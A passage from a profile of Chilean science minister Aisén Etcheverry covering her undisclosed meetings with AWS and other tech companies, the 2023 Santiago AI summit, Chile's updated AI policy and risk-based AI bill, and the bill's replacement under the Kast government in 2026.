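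Vial (2025), the head of the science ministry's legal division, disclosed these meetings in reply to a request from the journalist Francisca Skoknic. He also listed two later meetings with Google and one each with the chip company Nvidia and the data-centre company Equinix, all in San Francisco. None of the meetings appears in Chile's public lobbying register. Vial said that meetings on official missions abroad do not count as lobbying under the law, and cited a 2019 ruling by the Comptroller General. Skoknic had asked because Etcheverry claimed in a March 2025 newspaper column that she had met the chief executives of all five companies. Vial's list includes policy directors, vice-presidents and a board member, but no chief executive.

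The meetings did not break the two-year rule, which had stopped applying to her in mid-2020. A science minister has good reasons to talk to the largest cloud companies, and it would have been odd to meet Google and Meta but refuse AWS. But the timing was poor, and a public record made at the time would have helped her more than a list released on request 19 months later.

LaBot, the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism (CLIP) and Agência Pública published their investigation of her case in November 2025. It was part of a larger project on technology companies' influence over governments, which *How Big Tech’s 'Invisible Hand' Reaches Latin American Regulators* (Peñarredonda, Ronderos and colleagues, 2025) had introduced that September. The journalists called Etcheverry a textbook case of the "revolving door", the movement of people between companies and the public posts that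 affect them. They objected that the ruling had not slowed her career or kept her from dealing with AWS. As minister she led a plan to attract data centres, and AWS announced a 4-billion-dollar investment in May 2025 and inaugurated it in November 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS inaugura su tercera región latinoamericana en Chile* (2026).

The label fits her moves in 2018. It also fits Arancibia, who examined the same proposals and joined AWS as an adviser in May 2022. He told the journalists that his job there had nothing to do with the Data Observatory. The evidence that AWS influenced the data-centre plan through Etcheverry is much weaker. It consists mainly of the sequence of events and a meeting of the kind she also held with AWS's competitors.

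In her written reply, Etcheverry denied ever having a conflict of interest related to AWS. She said that the company had joined the Data Observatory through an open process and that her meetings abroad were publicly known. She did not address the journalists' question about what part AWS had played in shaping the data-centre policy. Agência Pública asked AWS a similar question, and the company answered only that Amazon deals with policymakers and regulators on many issues affecting its business.

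## What did she do and say about artificial intelligence as science minister?

As minister, Etcheverry hosted a regional summit on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2023. In May 2024 she presented an updated national AI policy and a bill to regulate the technology. She treated AI mostly as an opportunity Chile should not miss, and the risks she named were mainly to people's rights, such as discrimination and misuse of personal data. The bill was still in Congress when she left office, and in December 2026 the next government filed a text to replace it.

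### Her path to the cabinet

She left ANID less than three weeks after Boric became president in March 2022. According to Agência Pública, she first ran the interministerial coordination division at the presidency's general secretariat and then chaired the national science council. When she became science minister in March 2023, she was the third person to hold the post since Couve left it a year earlier.

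She joined Democratic Revolution, a left-wing party in Boric's coalition, only in August 2023, the same month the Comptroller General ruled on her work after AWS. The party later merged into the Broad Front.

### ChatGPT and the public sector

Etcheverry took office little more than three months after ChatGPT's release. A month later, she reconvened the experts who had advised the ministry on Chile's first AI policy, from 2021, and added new members. According to Mediabanco, she wanted to plan a policy for the consequences of such tools and said that people should deal with their fear of them through knowledge.

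Chile was the first country to carry out UNESCO's AI readiness assessment, which involved more than 300 people in seven discussion groups. The results led to the update of the national policy, according to Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), the explanatory message that opens the AI bill. In December 2023, her ministry and the presidency's general secretariat sent public bodies a circular on using AI responsibly. They also hoped to use it to find out how widely the administration was already using AI tools.

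She wanted the state to use more AI. In March 2024 she met about ten public offices that had AI or similar systems, including a chatbot for residents and an algorithm for detecting criminal networks. According to Semanario Local, she told them that AI could already give people better public services and that the state had a responsibility not to waste it. Her slides for the business association ICARE that May, *Proyecto de ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), listed more examples, such as a system that manages a hospital's waiting lists and one that flags risks to victims of domestic violence.

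Some of these systems could do serious harm if they failed, since a wrong risk score might leave a victim without protection and a wrong match might make someone a suspect. Several would probably have counted as high-risk under the bill she was presenting to ICARE, so the state would have been among the organisations with the most work to do to comply.

At a later event, while a data protection bill was still in Congress, she presented tools to help public bodies and their suppliers meet ethical standards. She called the tools essential for putting the AI policy into practice, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda.

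### The Santiago summit

On 23 and 24 October 2023, Etcheverry was the official host of a meeting in Santiago of ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean. Her ministry prepared the meeting with the Foreign Ministry, UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank.

She said at the opening that the main aim was a common voice on AI. The OECD and the United Nations were already discussing how to make the technology benefit humanity, and she thought Latin America had a lot to say. She hoped Chile would represent the region, La Región Hoy reported. She wanted the continent to commit to supporting AI while protecting personal data, preventing discrimination and making algorithms transparent.

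Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports that 18 countries attended the opening and 20 signed the final declaration. Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe's *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) lists risks to work, privacy, democracy and equality. The signatories complained that developing countries had little part in the global governance of AI. They wanted people in the region to help create the technology, not only supply raw data or label it by hand, which adds little value.

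The countries made modest commitments. On regulation, they agreed only to start analysing whether they needed new laws. They said they should monitor AI's effects on workers, especially the young, and consider ways to protect them. Their firmest decision was to set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. They chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024.

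The summit started work that continued after it, and a third ministerial summit in Santo Domingo approved a plan for 2026 and 2027 in June 2026, according to OECD's *Declaración de Santiago*. Etcheverry brought the governments together and put Chile at the head of the group. The declaration alone could not give them a common position in global negotiations, which would be a much larger achievement.

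### The updated AI policy

Etcheverry presented the new version of Chile's national AI policy in May 2024. The 2021 policy was meant to last ten years and remained in force, but her ministry thought the technology had outpaced the policy's section on governance and ethics. The ministry rewrote that section and drew up a new action plan.

The plan had 177 actions, with 14 ministries reporting on progress every six months. A hundred were due before Boric's term ended in March 2026, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024). They included training specialists, improving infrastructure and teaching the public about AI. Etcheverry said that Chile had waited during earlier waves of technological change and that this time it "decides to be a protagonist".

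She wrote the opening message of Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The policy has chapters on the effects of AI on work, children and adolescents, intellectual property and the environment. Most of these subjects belong to other ministries, which is presumably why so many ministries had to report. The remaining 77 actions depended on a government that might not share her priorities.

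### The AI bill

Boric sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024. Deputies had been working on their own AI bill since 2023, and Congress merged the two, according to Centro de Políticas Públicas UC's *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025).

The government took the basic idea from the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Etcheverry explained it by saying that an algorithm meant to influence people's emotions is not the same as one that recommends music. The examples below come from a ministry press release that Radio Nuevo Mundo published as *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), and the rules come from the message.

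| Risk level | Example | Rules in the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A system for making sexual deepfakes that exploit children | Ban |
| High | A system that filters job applications and assesses candidates | Risk management, documentation, event logs, human supervision, cybersecurity |
| Limited | A public service's chatbot that answers questions about its own work | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
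| No evident risk | A system that suggests films or songs | General principles, such as safety and non-discrimination |

The bill lists banned uses, including subliminal manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, and face databases built by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools could not use AI to assess people's emotions.

The bill also banned identifying people by their faces or other physical traits in live video of public places, but police and prosecutors could still do so to prevent or investigate anything more serious than a petty offence. That is a large exception, since the police are the most likely users of such systems. The Senate has since described the exceptions as very limited, so legislators may have narrowed them, or the description may understate them.

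The bill defines high and limited risk only in general terms. A new advisory council, with unpaid members from the state, universities, the technology industry and civil society, would propose lists of specific uses. The science ministry would then issue the list of high-risk uses as a regulation, which is easier to update than a law. But companies could not be sure of their duties until the list came out, and the ministry issuing it would also promote the industry.

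Companies would classify their own systems using the lists. Etcheverry stressed that they would not need a certificate or an official review before selling a product. If a high-risk system broke the rules, the company would have to switch it off, withdraw it or recall it.

The data protection agency would enforce the law and impose fines, and companies could appeal to the courts. The agency did not exist yet, because Congress was still debating the bill that would create it. The government chose it, arguing that every AI system runs on data. That is a weak reason, since a manipulative chatbot or an unreliable hiring system can do harm without breaking any rule on personal data. Using one agency would at least have been cheaper than setting up two.

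Companies would classify themselves and no one would check products in advance, so enforcement would depend on the agency finding out about problems. The bill would let anyone who noticed a serious incident report it to the agency, but the message does not describe reporting as a duty. The company running the AI system would often be the first to know about an incident and would have the least reason to report it.

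### Objections and her answers

The main objection was that the rules would hold back innovation. González (2025) argued in *La carrera por regular la inteligencia artificial* that rigid regulation could hinder technological development, and called for a flexible approach that still protected the public interest. González is a researcher at Faro UDD, a centre at Universidad del Desarrollo in Santiago.

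Etcheverry had already given a partial answer when she presented the bill. It would spare companies a review before sale and let public bodies set up controlled testing spaces, often called sandboxes, where a company could try out a new system for a limited time under an agreed plan. A company that kept to the plan could avoid administrative penalties but would still have to pay for any harm to others. Small companies would get priority access and could face lighter standards.

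She also argued that the bill would fit well with the rules of the countries Chile trades technology with. This is a good argument for companies that sell to Europe, since they have to follow the European rules anyway. It is weaker for those that sell only in Chile or to the United States, where, according to the message, the government was relying on voluntary commitments from companies.

The bill was more flexible than the European law, but complying with it would still have taken companies time and money. Anyone selling a hiring system would have had to document it, keep records and arrange for trained people to supervise it. Etcheverry argued that this burden was justified because people need protection from the more harmful uses of AI. According to the message, clear rules also give companies certainty.

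Business had a chance to influence the bill. The science ministry ran three discussion groups on it, for legislators' advisers, Senate experts and industry, according to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), slides from June 2025.

### Which risks she did not discuss

In these statements, Etcheverry did not mention the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, or of it causing a catastrophe. Neither risk appears in the Santiago Declaration. The bill does require human supervision of high-risk systems, but the purpose given in the message is to catch errors and bias.

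Her choice of risks is understandable, because Chile mostly uses AI that others develop, and a Chilean agency could act against a hiring system that discriminates. But a law that regulates AI according to how it is used offers little protection against a model that is dangerous whatever its user intends.

### Data centres

Etcheverry also led the National Data Centre Plan, which the government put into effect in December 2024 to make it easier to build data centres in Chile. Five months later AWS announced its $4 billion investment. She called it an example of the government's work to create "an environment where tech companies can thrive".

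The plan may have helped, but it cannot have prompted the investment, which Chile had been seeking since 2018. AWS said the project had been in preparation for years.

Environmental opposition to data centres in Chile has focused on water. Residents of Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, fought a Google project that would have drawn on local groundwater, and in early 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the project's permit. Making data centres easier to build could therefore conflict with the environmental aims of Etcheverry's AI policy.

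### Spokesperson and strategic planning

Etcheverry spent months as acting government spokesperson while Camila Vallejo was on maternity leave, until 9 July 2025, and the role involved her in disputes unrelated to science. In June 2025 she criticised Evelyn Matthei, a right-wing presidential candidate, over Punta Peuco, a prison for people convicted of crimes committed under the Pinochet dictatorship. Boric planned to change the prison's special status, and Matthei wanted to reverse the change. CNN Chile reported that Matthei told Etcheverry to be quiet and stick to science, and that several politicians defended the minister.

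She resigned on 22 July, only two weeks after returning to the science ministry full time, and Aldo Valle, a former university rector, replaced her. She became head of strategic planning for the presidency. According to press reports cited by Agência Pública, her task was to coordinate the government's last months and secure its legacy. That job presumably ended when José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026.

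### The bill under the next government

According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous" in August 2026 and wanted to follow the United States and Singapore, which put more weight on investment and innovation. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that by October she was preparing a version without risk categories. Experts warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, 2026).

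The Finance Ministry, the presidency's general secretariat and Kast's advisers also objected to Lincolao's draft on technical, legal and budgetary grounds. One objection was to a tax break that would let technology companies write off the full cost of their investments at once, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

Her text was still not ready in early November, when a Senate committee stopped waiting and unanimously approved the existing bill in general terms. That version still had the four risk levels and fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). The maximum fine is about 1.4 million US dollars, enough to ruin a start-up but very little for Amazon or Google.

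The government filed its replacement for Etcheverry's bill on 4 December 2026, the committee's deadline. The replacement would allow companies to develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leave penalties to other laws, according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026). It leaves the tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate. Etcheverry's bill did not require prior authorisation either, so the bigger change is that the replacement drops the bill's own system of penalties.
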